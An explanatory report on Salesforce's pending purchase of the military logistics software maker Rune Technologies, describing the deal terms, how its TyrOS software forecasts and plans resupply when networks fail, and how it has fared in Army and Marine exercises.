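# Salesforce's acquisition of Rune Technologies

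## What Salesforce agreed to buy

Rune Technologies is an American software company that makes planning tools for military logistics. Its product, TyrOS, forecasts what a unit will need, suggests how to allocate available resources and plans the transport. On 29 October 2026 Salesforce, one of the world's largest business software companies, announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Rune, which is a binding contract to complete the purchase if certain conditions are met at closing. Rune will join Missionforce, the defence and national security business that Salesforce launched in September 2025.

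TyrOS supports what the armed forces call sustainment, which means keeping a force supplied, maintained, transported and staffed. Much of this work resembles running a large company's depots. Salesforce's *U.S. Air Force Leverages Missionforce to Modernize Sustainment and Operations* describes one case, a vehicle fleet worth $13.5 billion. Staff on air bases use Salesforce's software to arrange vehicle movements, log arrivals and record whether vehicles are fit for use. The software has supported more than 51,000 requests.

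Supply units close to the fighting often have no working network, because the enemy jams their radios or because transmitting would give away their position. They need edge software, which runs on equipment near its users and can work without a distant data centre. A laptop in a vehicle holds both the program and the data, so planning can continue when the connection drops. TyrOS is edge software. It keeps working with little or no connection and exchanges records when the network returns, according to Dina (2026) in *Salesforce to buy military AI startup Rune for a reported $375m*.

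### Salesforce and Missionforce

Salesforce became known for customer relationship management software, which companies' sales and service staff use to keep customer records. It sells mostly by subscription. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the three months to 31 October 2026, up 13 percent on the year, and a company forecast of $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion for the full fiscal year. Salesforce has also been buying other companies rapidly. Reuters' *Salesforce to buy defense tech firm Rune in military business push* (2026) lists agreements to buy Braze, a maker of marketing software, for about $5.66 billion, the customer service company Fin for $3.6 billion, and the data management company Informatica for $8 billion. According to Reuters, the deals come as investors worry that AI will erode demand for traditional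 software. Rune's reported price of $375 million is much smaller, equal to about three days of Salesforce's revenue.

Missionforce is the part of Salesforce that sells to the armed forces and national security agencies. Its head is Kendall Collins, who joined the company in 2023 and was chief of staff to its chief executive, Marc Benioff. OODA Loop's *Salesforce launches ‘Missionforce,’ a national security-focused business unit* lists personnel, logistics and decision making as three areas of defence work into which the unit was to bring AI, so logistics was part of the plan a year before the Rune deal. Salesforce also had military customers well before it created the brand. In a launch statement carried by Intelligence Community News' *Salesforce unveils Missionforce*, Collins cited a "long history" of defence work and partnerships with the Army, Navy and Air Force.

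When it announced the Rune deal, Salesforce said its defence business was growing 80 percent a year and had customers in all six branches of the US military. Resilience Media's *Scoop* (2026) applies the 80 percent to Missionforce since its launch, while Reuters applies it to the defence business as a whole. Reuters' reading is more natural, since Missionforce is barely a year old and has almost no earlier year to grow from. Neither report gives a dollar figure, and the business may still be small despite its growth rate.

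The largest known agreement in that business is with the Army, which Salesforce (2026) announced in January 2026. The Army can spend up to $5.6 billion under it over ten years but has not committed to spending that amount. Missionforce is the name of the business, but the legal party to the agreement is Computable Insights LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary that Salesforce describes as dedicated to its national security operations.

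### Rune and its founders

David Tuttle, Rune's chief executive, and Peter Goldsborough founded the company in 2024. Both came from leadership roles at Anduril, a US company that makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. They set out to change how military units plan supply, which the units did with spreadsheets and whiteboards.

A supply officer might collect fuel and ammunition counts from four companies by radio, type them into a spreadsheet and send the file up to the next headquarters, where someone merges it with five others. The merged sheet may be hours old when a commander reads it. It records what units had, so the officer still has to work out what they will have burned or fired by tomorrow night. If one company moves or loses its fuel truck, somebody has to redo the sums by hand. A whiteboard also can't be read by anyone outside the tent. Spreadsheets do work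 without a network, however, and any replacement has to as well.

In a September 2025 release, Rune Technologies (2025) called itself "a pioneer in AI-enabled predictive analytics and decision support for military logistics". The release also announced early agreements with the Marine Corps and the Army, and an investment from In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit investor that serves the US national security community. Salesforce's release about the sale, as carried by Targeted News Service, instead emphasizes where the software runs. It describes Rune as an "edge-native technology provider", meaning that its engineers designed for disconnected equipment from the start. *Salesforce buys Rune Technologies for new defense portfolio* (Metinko, 2026) calls Rune a developer of both software and hardware. How much hardware Rune makes is unclear, but it could affect the antitrust position, as explained below.

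When it agreed to sell, Rune was a young company that had raised about $30 million from investors including In-Q-Tel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Salesforce said the Army and Marine Corps were already using Rune's software. In June 2026, the Army had awarded Rune a contract for TyrOS with a stated value of $99 million.

### The terms

Salesforce announced on 29 October that it had signed an agreement to buy Rune, that Rune would become part of Missionforce, and that it expected the deal to close in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027. It did not disclose a price, as both Dina and EconoTimes' *Salesforce Agrees to Buy Rune to Extend Its Defense Logistics Business* (2026) note. Resilience Media reported a price of $375 million in cash and shares, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deal. Neither company answered its request for comment.

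Salesforce probably did not disclose the price because it did not have to. US securities rules require listed companies to publish the terms of agreements that are material to their investors, and a purchase worth under one percent of annual revenue is unlikely to qualify. Salesforce has been more open about larger deals. When it agreed to buy Fin in June, Salesforce (2026) gave the price as approximately $3.6 billion, "subject to customary purchase price adjustments". These adjustments usually account for the target company's cash, debt and unpaid bills on closing day, so the final price can differ slightly from the published one.

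Salesforce says it agreed to buy Rune because Rune's product complements Missionforce. It describes Missionforce as the system of record at headquarters, meaning the authoritative source of an organisation's data, and Rune as the layer at the front. Tuttle spoke of "connecting operational logistics from the frontline to the enterprise". Collins called the deal Salesforce's "most significant acquisition" in national security. People with an interest in the sale made all these statements on the day they announced it.

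Salesforce numbers each fiscal year by the calendar year in which it ends, so the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 runs from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027. Salesforce announced the agreement on 29 October 2026. If it keeps to its timetable, the acquisition will close within 94 days of the announcement.

### From signing to completion

A definitive agreement fixes the price and terms, but ownership does not transfer until closing. Before then, the two companies must operate separately. Salesforce can plan how to combine the products, for example, but it cannot direct Rune's bids or set its prices.

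Reuters reported the quarter in which the deal was expected to close but gave no conditions. Purchases of private US companies usually have similar conditions. The seller's shareholders must approve the deal, which can take just a day if the company is backed by a few venture funds. The statements each side made about itself in the contract must still be true at closing, and the target's business must not have seriously deteriorated since signing. Buyers of young technology companies also commonly require that named engineers agree to stay. The parties must also have obtained any government clearance the law requires.

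US law restricts the transfer of a federal contract from one company to another, so if Salesforce bought Rune's assets, including its Army contract, the government would have to agree to accept Salesforce as the contractor. Buyers usually avoid this by acquiring the company itself. Rune would then survive as a legal entity, and its contracts would stay in its name. A contractor cleared to hold classified material must also report a change of ownership to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Because Salesforce is American, the deal should not need the government's foreign investment review, which can delay defence deals for months.

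Antitrust review is the clearance most likely to affect the timetable. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large enough deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before closing, then wait, normally for 30 days. If the agencies want to investigate further, they issue a second request, a demand for documents that can add months. The basic threshold for notification, which the Commission adjusts every year, is $133.9 million for 2026, and the reported price of Rune is 2.8 times that.

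The price alone does not settle the matter, however. Above $535.5 million a filing is due whatever the size of the companies, unless an exemption applies. For deals between the two figures, which is where Rune's reported price falls, the law also looks at how big each side is. One must have annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million, and Salesforce passes that easily. The other has to reach $26.8 million, and for a target that does no manufacturing only total assets count towards this lower figure. (Its sales would matter only if they reached $267.8 million.)

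Rune is a private company, and its balance sheet is not public. It had raised about $30 million in total and had been paying staff since 2024, so its assets could plausibly be above or below the threshold. If Rune manufactures hardware on a significant scale, annual sales of $26.8 million would also be enough. But the test uses the most recent regular annual accounts, which may well predate the Army contract of June 2026. At the reported price, a filing is therefore possible but not certain.

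Outsiders may never learn which it was, because the agencies keep these filings confidential and normally publish a notice only if they grant a request to end the waiting period early. If a filing is required, the public facts suggest that a long investigation is unlikely. Salesforce presents Rune's product as an addition to its own, and antitrust officials worry most about mergers between close competitors.

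### Where the deal stands

Salesforce tends to add an editor's note to the top of its original announcement when it completes a purchase. It did this for Cimulate, a product search company, on 3 March 2026, and for Qualified, a maker of AI marketing software, recording completion on 1 April 2026. The top of the Rune announcement is therefore the first place to look for news of completion.

The last dated report on the Rune deal, Dina's of 1 November 2026, describes an agreement to buy, so the purchase was pending as of that report. No report of its closing had surfaced by 2 December, when Salesforce published its quarterly results. That day, Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reported that Salesforce had closed its purchase of Fin and had newly announced deals to buy Braze and the customer service company Cresta.

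A month without news is little indication of whether the deal is in trouble. If the companies had filed for antitrust clearance the day they signed, the 30-day period would have ended on Saturday, 28 November, and the law would have moved the deadline to Monday, 30 November. Companies commonly take a couple of weeks or more to prepare a filing, which would push the deadline to mid-December or later.

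Earlier purchases suggest that the January target is achievable but does not leave much spare time. BIIA's *Salesforce Signs Definitive Agreement to Acquire Qualified* dates the announcement of that deal to 17 December 2025, and Salesforce completed it 105 days later. The same interval from 29 October would end on 11 February 2027, in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Fin, a far larger purchase, took between seven and twenty weeks, if it closed within the quarter as Wheatley reports. Salesforce expects to close in the fourth quarter, but missing that target would not by itself end the agreement. Such contracts normally set a later date after which either side may withdraw.

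## How Rune's software plans supplies when the network fails

If the purchase closes, Salesforce will mainly get TyrOS, a program that plans supplies in a repeating cycle. It collects figures on supplies and vehicles, forecasts what a unit will use, warns of shortfalls and proposes deliveries. Someone decides whether to act on a proposal, the trucks move, and new figures start the cycle again. Nearly all public information about this process comes from Rune, which has described in some detail what TyrOS does but disclosed little about how it works internally.

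### Collecting stock and equipment data

A fuel forecast starts with the amount of fuel on hand. Soldiers often measure this by lowering a stick into the tank and reading the level, according to Peter Goldsborough, Rune's chief technology officer, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Rune Technologies' Peter Goldsborough on modernizing military logistics* (2025). TyrOS takes in data from official military systems, other software and PDF files, and people can also enter figures by hand. Soldiers and Marines in the smallest units had begun to file supply reports by phone, and Rune was working on connecting to those reports.

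The data cover transport, maintenance, personnel, operations and geography as well as supplies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform*. A planner needs all of them, because fuel at a depot is no help without a working truck, a rested driver and an open road. Marine planners have to query several databases to gather such data, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026), and the Marines in the Pacific are trying a product from another company, Tagup, to speed this up.

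TyrOS's links to the Army's records were unfinished in March 2026, when Rune Technologies (2026) announced an 18-month contract to refine the software to work with two Army systems. Global Combat Support System-Army is the service's main record of supplies and maintenance, and the Joint Battle Command Platform shows maps and messages on screens in vehicles. Until Rune finishes, units may have to type in some of the data from these systems or import it as files.

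Rune has also started making hardware to speed up the counting. Rune Technologies' *Rune Launches TyrSense to Track Personnel and Supplies Offline* calls TyrSense the company's first suite of hardware products, and Goldsborough describes the hardware as "deliberately simple". So far it consists of rugged tags that a soldier scans at close range when a person or a pallet changes hands. Each scan records a status and the location of the checkpoint where it happens, so the tags still work when the enemy jams GPS. But a pallet between checkpoints has only a last known position. The tags also can't measure liquids, and Rune's sensors for fuel and water were still in development when it announced the tags, so soldiers will keep using the dipstick for now.

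Some vehicles can report their own condition. In June 2026 Shift5 (2026), which collects data from the onboard systems of military equipment, announced a partnership to supply TyrOS with near real-time readings. Rune also offers a toolkit that lets makers of driverless vehicles send TyrOS each vehicle's position, fuel, battery charge, faults and payload capacity. Rune has not published how much of the data in TyrOS arrives automatically and how much is entered by hand. The proportion matters because hand-entered figures are the most likely to be late.

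### Forecasting use

Rune's software bases its forecasts on past consumption, the details of the mission, and "doctrinal standards", according to the company's home page. These standards are planning rates that the armed forces publish, such as how much fuel a type of vehicle burns in an hour.

As a hypothetical example, a unit has 20 vehicles that each burn fuel at a standard rate of 15 litres an hour, and its mission requires ten hours of driving a day. The forecast is 20 × 15 × 10, or 3,000 litres a day. If the commander adds a night march and the vehicles run for 15 hours, the forecast rises to 4,500 litres. If the unit's records show that these vehicles burn 18 litres an hour in soft sand, that figure replaces the standard rate, and the forecast for the ten-hour day becomes 3,600 litres.

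A person can do this calculation for one unit and one kind of supply. Machine learning becomes useful when consumption depends on many things at once, such as temperature, load, slope and engine age, because a program can estimate the effect of each from past records. Rune says it uses machine learning but names no type of model on its home page. Sacra's *Rune Technologies*, an analyst's profile, lists time-series models, which extend patterns in past readings, and gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Sacra gives no source and Rune has not confirmed the claim, but it is plausible because both are common choices for this kind of data and can run on a laptop.

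Rune has published no figures for the accuracy of its forecasts. A useful figure would give the error for a specific commodity a stated number of days ahead, alongside the error of a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". An average across all supplies would be of little use, because food use depends mostly on the number of people and almost any method predicts it well, whereas a unit may fire very little ammunition one day and most of its stock the next.

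### Finding the shortfall

TyrOS uses the forecast to produce what Rune calls "predictive alerting". The company hasn't explained what triggers an alert, but a standard calculation from stock management gives the idea:

Latest time to order = (stock − reserve) ÷ daily use − delivery time

Suppose the unit has 12,000 litres of fuel, wants to keep 3,000 in reserve and uses 3,000 a day. The 9,000 litres above the reserve will last three days. Delivery takes two days, so the unit can wait one day before ordering. The night march raises use to 4,500 litres a day. The 9,000 litres then last only two days, so the unit must order now. At 6,000 litres a day, an order placed now is already half a day late. The unit would start on its reserve after a day and a half, and the delivery would arrive as the tanks ran dry.

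Nobody knows tomorrow's fuel use exactly, so the time left to order is often best given as a range. A planner who expects to use between 3,000 and 4,500 litres a day has between zero and one day left to order. If running out would be much worse than receiving fuel early, it makes sense to order now. There is no public information on whether TyrOS shows users a range or a single number.

A bad network also shortens the margin. If a unit has a one-day margin and expects its next connection in 30 hours, it has to order during the current one.

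Forecasting could let a headquarters send supplies before anyone asks for them. *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, a University of Arkansas paper, criticizes the usual method, in which a unit notices a need, submits a request and waits for a response. The paper accepts that this works at a home base but describes it as a liability in large-scale operations. A headquarters with a good forecast could send fuel to a unit that has gone silent, but it would be relying on its own estimate of what that unit had used, with no new reading to correct it.

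### Proposing a delivery

When a unit needs fuel, planners must also decide which fuel to send, on which truck and by which road. Goldsborough said TyrOS's recommendations account for available transport, usable routes and the crews who can move the equipment. Rune also told Military & Aerospace Electronics that TyrOS uses scheduling and optimisation software.

Such software generally lists possible deliveries, removes those that break a rule (for example, the truck is too small or the driver has been awake too long) and scores the rest against a goal. If a depot has one tanker, and the unit in the example has a day left to order while its neighbour has four, the goal of avoiding shortages would send the tanker to the first unit. But if the neighbour is to lead an attack in the morning, the commander may want its tanks filled first. Somebody has to enter that priority into the program, and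 Rune has not published what goal TyrOS uses or who can change it.

Choosing a route involves a similar judgement. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes how AI tools in general combine threat reports, terrain and weather forecasts to keep convoys away from ambushes. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter, lists threat-aware routing among the functions of TyrOS itself. Suppose the two-day road is safe, and a one-day road passes within range of enemy guns. At 6,000 litres a day, an order that would arrive half a day late by the safe road would arrive with half a day to spare by the short one. An optimiser can compare the two roads only if someone has assigned a value to the risk to the drivers.

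Sacra reports, again without giving a source, that a user can generate a resupply plan with one click. Rune Technologies said in its June 2026 contract announcement that Saga, an AI agent it had built on TyrOS, condenses days of planning into seconds. The company did not specify there which planning task it had timed or how good the resulting plans were. The quality of the plans matters more, because a fast plan saves little time if staff must spend a day correcting it.

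### Approving and updating the plan

Rune describes TyrOS's output as recommendations and "decision support", which implies that a person decides. It has not published what that person sees, who may approve what, or what happens if nobody responds. IDGA, which organises defence conferences, calls TyrOS a "resilient, explainable decision layer" in a profile of the company. A good explanation of the fuel order would show the stock figure and its age, the assumed daily use and the delivery time, so that an officer who knew about the night march could see that 3,000 litres was too low. Rune's public descriptions include no sample explanation.

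Approval matters more when a truck has no driver, because a human driver will probably question an absurd order, while a driverless truck may carry it out. Rune's toolkit for driverless vehicles lets them send data to TyrOS and receive tasks through it. Rune has not said whether a person must approve each task.

Once a delivery sets off, the program must update the plan and record the fuel in transit separately from stock at the depot or the unit. If it counted a 5,000-litre load as the unit's stock on departure, the unit in the example would seem to have more than two and a half days left to order when it really had one. If the tanker then broke down, nobody would notice the shortage until late. Tags on pallets help because each scan confirms that the load has got at least that far.

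Updating also lets the program learn by comparing its forecasts with what the unit used. Rune has not disclosed how often it retrains TyrOS's models or whether a disconnected laptop can retrain them. A model that can be retrained only at headquarters would keep making the same mistake throughout a long outage.

### What a disconnected laptop can do

Goldsborough said Rune designed the software to run on a laptop in a jungle or a trench. Sacra adds that it can run on servers already in military command posts, and Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that it can also run in the cloud. Rune has published no minimum requirements for processor, memory or power.

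In the fuel example, an officer with edge software can enter a new dipstick reading during an outage, see that use has risen and work out that the order must go today. If the program depended on a distant data centre, the officer would have to go back to working this out with pencil and paper.

The laptop can't send the order, though, so the officer still has to reach the depot by voice radio or messenger. The laptop also can't receive news that a neighbouring unit has 20,000 litres to spare, that the depot has promised its fuel to someone else, or that a bridge on the route is down. People in the unit can keep its own figures current by counting, but the figures for everyone else start to age as soon as the link fails. After two days, a proposal to collect fuel from the neighbour is little more than a guess.

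Each machine can also store only a limited amount of data. Smashing Magazine's *The Architecture Of Local-First Web Development* (2026), which gives general advice on software that stores data locally, recommends the method for field work with unreliable connections but calls it physically impractical for datasets too big for the user's device. A brigade's stock counts would fit easily on a laptop, but detailed maps of a whole region and years of readings from every vehicle might not, so someone has to choose in advance what to load. An enemy could also learn a unit's stocks and delivery routes from a captured laptop, so encryption and a way to lock out lost machines matter more than they would in an office.

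Outages are often partial. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports on a mock battle in the Mojave Desert in which the Army's 4th Infantry Division used a prototype command system called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets. The episode shows that the Army's newest system still has the problem that Rune says it can solve. TyrOS is one of the applications in NGC2, but Axios does not say which parts failed, so the episode is not evidence about TyrOS in particular.

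### When two units assign the same truck

Disconnected units keep making decisions, and some will conflict. For example, two units, A and B, might share a truck. Both lose contact with headquarters and with each other, and both laptops show the truck as free at 6 a.m. the next day. At 8 p.m., A assigns it to carry fuel. At 9 p.m., B assigns it to carry ammunition. Each plan is sensible given what that unit could see, but when the network returns at 11 p.m., the combined records show the truck assigned to both jobs at 6 a.m.

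TyrOS synchronises when a connection returns, which according to Sacra can be by radio, satellite or cellular network. Some software can also use a mesh network, in which nearby devices pass data directly to one another. This helps in cases like the one in LaBeau's *The Cascading Complexity of Offline-First Sync*, where three warehouse workers less than 400 feet apart cannot share stock updates because the Wi-Fi access point has failed. A mesh could let A and B compare plans while both were still out of touch with headquarters, but it would not settle who gets the truck. Rune has not disclosed how TyrOS settles such conflicts, so the methods below are general ones that any software of this type could use.

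IoT For All, a technology website, describes an approach in which the program changes its local data immediately and queues the change to send later. The user can keep working, but the local data may come to differ from other users' data, and the developer has to choose a rule for resolving conflicts.

The simplest rule is to keep the latest entry. B assigned the truck an hour after A, so B gets it and the program discards A's booking. Every laptop soon shows the same plan automatically. But A's fuel no longer has a truck, and unless the program warns A, its officers may find out only when nothing arrives. The rule also ignores importance, so a late booking for spare tents would displace an earlier one for blood. And it depends on accurate clocks, which laptops usually set over a network or from GPS. A jammed unit may have neither. If A's clock is 90 minutes fast, its 8 p.m. booking is marked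 9.30 p.m., and the program keeps it instead of B's 9 p.m. booking.

Another approach is to keep both bookings and flag the conflict for a person. An officer at the headquarters above both units can ask which load is more urgent, find a second truck or send the first on two trips. Neither booking is lost, and someone with authority makes the choice. But this takes the officer's time, and a long outage across many units could produce hundreds of conflicts at once, just when the staff are busiest. The network also has to return early enough. If it comes back at seven, the truck has already left with one unit's cargo, and the officer can only find another way to move the other's.

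Headquarters can prevent the clash by reserving capacity in advance. Before the units separate, it might let A use the truck in the mornings and B use it in the afternoons. Neither can then book the other's hours, even if the outage lasts a week. But if A has nothing to move on Tuesday morning, the truck stands idle while B's ammunition waits, because B can't tell that the truck is free. Headquarters must also guess each unit's needs correctly beforehand, and decide what happens to the reservation if a unit stays silent for longer than expected.

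A sensible design would probably mix these methods. Reservations suit scarce things that two units cannot share, such as fuel tankers. Keeping the latest entry works for a unit's report of its own position, since a newer position replaces an older one. A person should settle any remaining conflicts that would leave somebody without supplies.

Stock counts need different treatment from all of these. Say two laptops both show 12,000 litres in a shared tank. While disconnected, one records a withdrawal of 1,000 litres and shows 11,000, and the other records a withdrawal of 2,000 and shows 10,000. Keeping only the latest entry would give the wrong total, because the tank now holds 9,000. A program that stores each withdrawal, and not just the new total, can subtract both and get the right answer. Data structures called conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, do this kind of merging automatically.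 LaBeau argues that they are not enough on their own. In the truck example, a CRDT can guarantee that every laptop ends up with the same list of bookings, but that list may still have one truck going to two places.

### How the planning can go wrong

The most ordinary failure is an old stock count. Suppose the unit's figure of 12,000 litres is a day old and it has used 3,000 since. It has 9,000 left, of which 6,000 is above its reserve. That will last two days, so the unit must order now, but the screen still shows a day to spare. The error shows up as a sudden drop when somebody next reads the dipstick, or as a large correction when the network returns. Showing the age of each count would help, as would subtracting the expected use since it was taken. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026), an article in an Army journal, gives an example of what a commander might see: "At current consumption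 rates, Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours". That forecast would be useless if the count were 18 hours old. Olsen, a colonel who works on the Army's requirements for command systems, writes that early experiments with predictive tools improved planning only when the units' data were timely and reliable.

Rune's chief executive, David Tuttle, has similarly argued that planners cannot move missile stocks ahead of need without near-real-time figures on missile use. TBPN Digest's *Rune Technologies raises $24M Series A to modernize military logistics* (2025) reports that he cited the heavy use of American surface-to-air missiles during 12 days of operations in the Middle East. He was making a case for his product, but his argument also describes its main weakness, since an outage cuts off those figures.

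Forecasts also fail when an operation is unlike anything in the records or uses equipment too new to have a history. Goldsborough observed that supply shipments arrived intact during the war on terror because American forces controlled the air. A model trained on data from those years would predict that shipments will keep arriving. Exercises provide newer data, but troops fire blanks in them, as the tank crews and snipers did in the Mojave, and the number of rounds they use depends on the training plan rather than an enemy.

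This kind of failure can be recognised because the errors are all in the same direction. If the forecast is 3,000 litres a day and the unit uses 4,200, then 4,400, then 4,700, the cause is unlikely to be bad luck. A staff that checks the forecast against actual use every evening will notice by the second or third day. It can then fall back on published planning rates or order earlier. With the margins in the fuel example, though, three days would be too late, so officers who know that an operation is unusual should distrust the forecast from the start.

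People can also trust a recommendation too much, which researchers call automation bias. It is hard to notice because it looks like efficiency. The signs are approvals that take seconds, plans that nobody ever edits, and an approval rate that stays the same on days when the data are poor. A commander can test for it during training by secretly entering a wrong figure into the program and watching whether anyone objects. Olsen writes that units must learn to interpret forecasts as well as view dashboards, which takes training and repetition. Speed may make this harder, because officers who get a plan from Saga in seconds won't learn its weaknesses as they would by spending two days building it by hand.

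Olsen considers logistics a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern readiness and resupply, not lethal action. That reasoning is fair for late rations but less convincing for ammunition in a battle. Business Insider's *The US Army wants to track ammo and supplies at war* points out that assaults stall and defences crumble when supply lines break down. The amount of checking should therefore depend on the consequences of a wrong plan. A unit might reasonably approve food deliveries in batches but examine each ammunition run.

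### Who is responsible for the decision

Army command policy makes commanders responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do. A commander can let a supply officer approve routine deliveries, and that officer is then accountable for careless approvals. The commander is still accountable if the unit runs out of fuel. Rune must provide the Army with software that does what the contract requires, but it does not take over the decision to send a convoy down a particular road.

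Applying this division after something has gone wrong takes evidence of what the officer saw at the time, including stock figures that may since have been corrected. Synchronisation replaces old figures with corrected ones, so if the program kept only the current version, an officer who made a reasonable decision from bad data could later look negligent. In its public descriptions of TyrOS, Rune does not say whether the program keeps earlier versions.

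## How the software has performed with Army and Marine Corps units

Soldiers and Marines have used TyrOS in exercises since at least August 2025, and some of their officers have praised it. Nobody has published a figure for how accurate its forecasts were, how many shortages it prevented or how much time it saved.

Most of the public record on TyrOS describes demonstrations, in which the software performs a task while people watch, usually with the maker's engineers present. Companies and military offices often describe their work with such software as testing or deployment, which can mean anything from a demonstration to routine use. A trial measures the software against a standard set beforehand, such as the unit's existing method. In routine use, a unit relies on the software for everyday work and has given up its old spreadsheet.

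### Artillery ammunition at XVIII Airborne Corps

The most detailed military account is *From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026), by two logistics planners at XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that commands several Army divisions. The paper explains that the planners had to know how much artillery ammunition was left whenever the corps met to choose targets, so they kept contacting the units below them and added up the answers by hand.

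In spring 2025 they realised that the artillery's software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), already held some of the ammunition figures. It controls fire missions and logs the rounds fired in each. During an exercise in May, engineers from the software company Palantir linked AFATDS to an ammunition chart in the corps' main command system, Maven Smart System. The link was unstable because the AFATDS terminal's network address kept changing.

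The planners tried again during the Scarlet Dragon 25-3 exercise, from 11 to 15 August. This time Rune and another software company, Govini, also connected their products, and all the connections lasted the whole exercise. TyrOS used the record of rounds fired to generate options for resupply. Payne and Tan consider this a major success.

The exercise is good evidence that TyrOS can turn a live feed into proposals, but the quality of those proposals is unknown. Payne and Tan do not report how many an experienced officer would have accepted, or how they compared with a plan made by hand. Three companies' products ran on the same data for five days, but the article does not compare them. Rune's main selling point is what its software does when the connection fails, but the technical achievement in this exercise was keeping a connection up, and the article does not mention anyone cutting communications.

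Payne and Tan acknowledge the weaknesses. A soldier at the gun still types in the kind and number of rounds, so a typing error would pass into the supply figures, and the corps still needs ordinary status reports to check its stocks. The forecasts assumed that every unit fires its full controlled supply rate (the daily ration of ammunition that higher headquarters allows it) and that every resupply mission succeeds. Both assumptions are unrealistic in a war. Payne and Tan present this forecasting method as the corps' own and do not say whether TyrOS also used it. If it did, the exercise did not test Rune's forecasting models.

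### The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory experiments with new equipment and ways of fighting. In September 2025 Rune Technologies announced an agreement to develop logistics software and deliver it to the laboratory "for testing and evaluation". Lieutenant Colonel Tim Smith of the laboratory praised the software as "purpose-built" for places where an enemy disrupts communications. He said this as the work began, so he was describing how the software was designed rather than how it had performed.

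Neither Rune nor the laboratory has published findings from that work, but the Marines later used TyrOS in a larger project in 2026, which suggests that the laboratory found no disqualifying problems.

### The 4th Infantry Division

The Army's largest experiment with TyrOS is part of NGC2, the command system that soldiers used in the Mojave. The Army wants NGC2 to give commanders, artillery crews, intelligence staff and supply officers the same data. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, a team led by Anduril had 11 months to deliver a prototype to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The division has tested successive versions in the Ivy Sting exercises since September 2025.

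Donahue, the Army's logistics chief, writes in *The Future of Sustainment* (2026) that at Ivy Sting 2, one of the first exercises, the division had trouble making artillery resupply keep pace with its new fire-control software. If guns can fire sooner and more often, they also run out of ammunition sooner, and a supply chain that waits for requests falls further behind. Rune's software might help with this problem.

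The Ivy Sting 4 exercise had begun by late January 2026. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that a tank, a Bradley fighting vehicle and several Stryker armoured vehicles carried sensors that sent their fuel and ammunition levels directly to NGC2. The exercise also simulated a jammer that cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, said the squadron could still follow the battle and carry out its tasks. He said data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions once the squadron had eliminated the jammer.

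Scott's account is the best public evidence that NGC2 can survive an outage, but it may not involve TyrOS. Defense One does not name the software, and Rune did not announce that it had joined Anduril's team until February. Scott was also talking about data feeds in general. Reconciling two sets of stock records, or two bookings for one truck, is harder than forwarding a backlog of position reports.

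When Rune Technologies joined the Anduril-led team, it described a six-month effort to refine TyrOS for use across the Army division. Tom Keane, a senior vice president at Anduril, said in the same release that TyrOS had connected to important data sources "within hours" and shared data between vehicles and command posts. Fast connection matters for a system with dozens of applications. But Keane's company leads the team, and he gave no results for forecasting or resupply. Business Insider reports that the Army has integrated TyrOS into NGC2 over a series of exercises, with soldiers and companies adjusting the system as they go.

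The whole division used NGC2 at Ivy Mass in spring 2026. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, written for the Army, Bailey and Walker (2026) report that a red team playing the enemy hit units with cyber and electronic attacks. Commanders also made more use of AI tools, including some for "predictive sustainment". The Army's goals for the exercise included faster decisions and keeping essential systems available under attack. Bailey and Walker do not report whether the exercise met these goals, and they do not mention TyrOS by name.

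MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026) reports that the number of soldiers' devices connected to the network grew from about 10 to more than 2,500 between Ivy Sting 5 and Ivy Mass, and that 40 applications were running. These published figures measure the network's size and don't show whether its supply forecasts were good. A soldier also used AI coding tools to build a maintenance application that writes directly into Global Combat Support System-Army, one of the two systems that Rune was still working to connect with in March. Connecting to that system is evidently feasible, and soldiers may be able to build some simpler tools without Rune.

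Olsen had written in January that the Army would test predictive logistics "at scale" at Project Convergence Capstone 6, the July 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, that about 8,900 people took part, including parts of the brigade that supplies the division. He told reporters that NGC2 was "ready but not done", according to Axios. Public accounts of the exercise describe the connection failures covered earlier but give no results for TyrOS.

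### The security memo

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo warning of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in the NGC2 prototype (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

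The Army replied that it had already mitigated the problems. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told Washington Technology that the company had since turned on existing features of its Lattice software that the first prototype had not used (*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July*, 2025).

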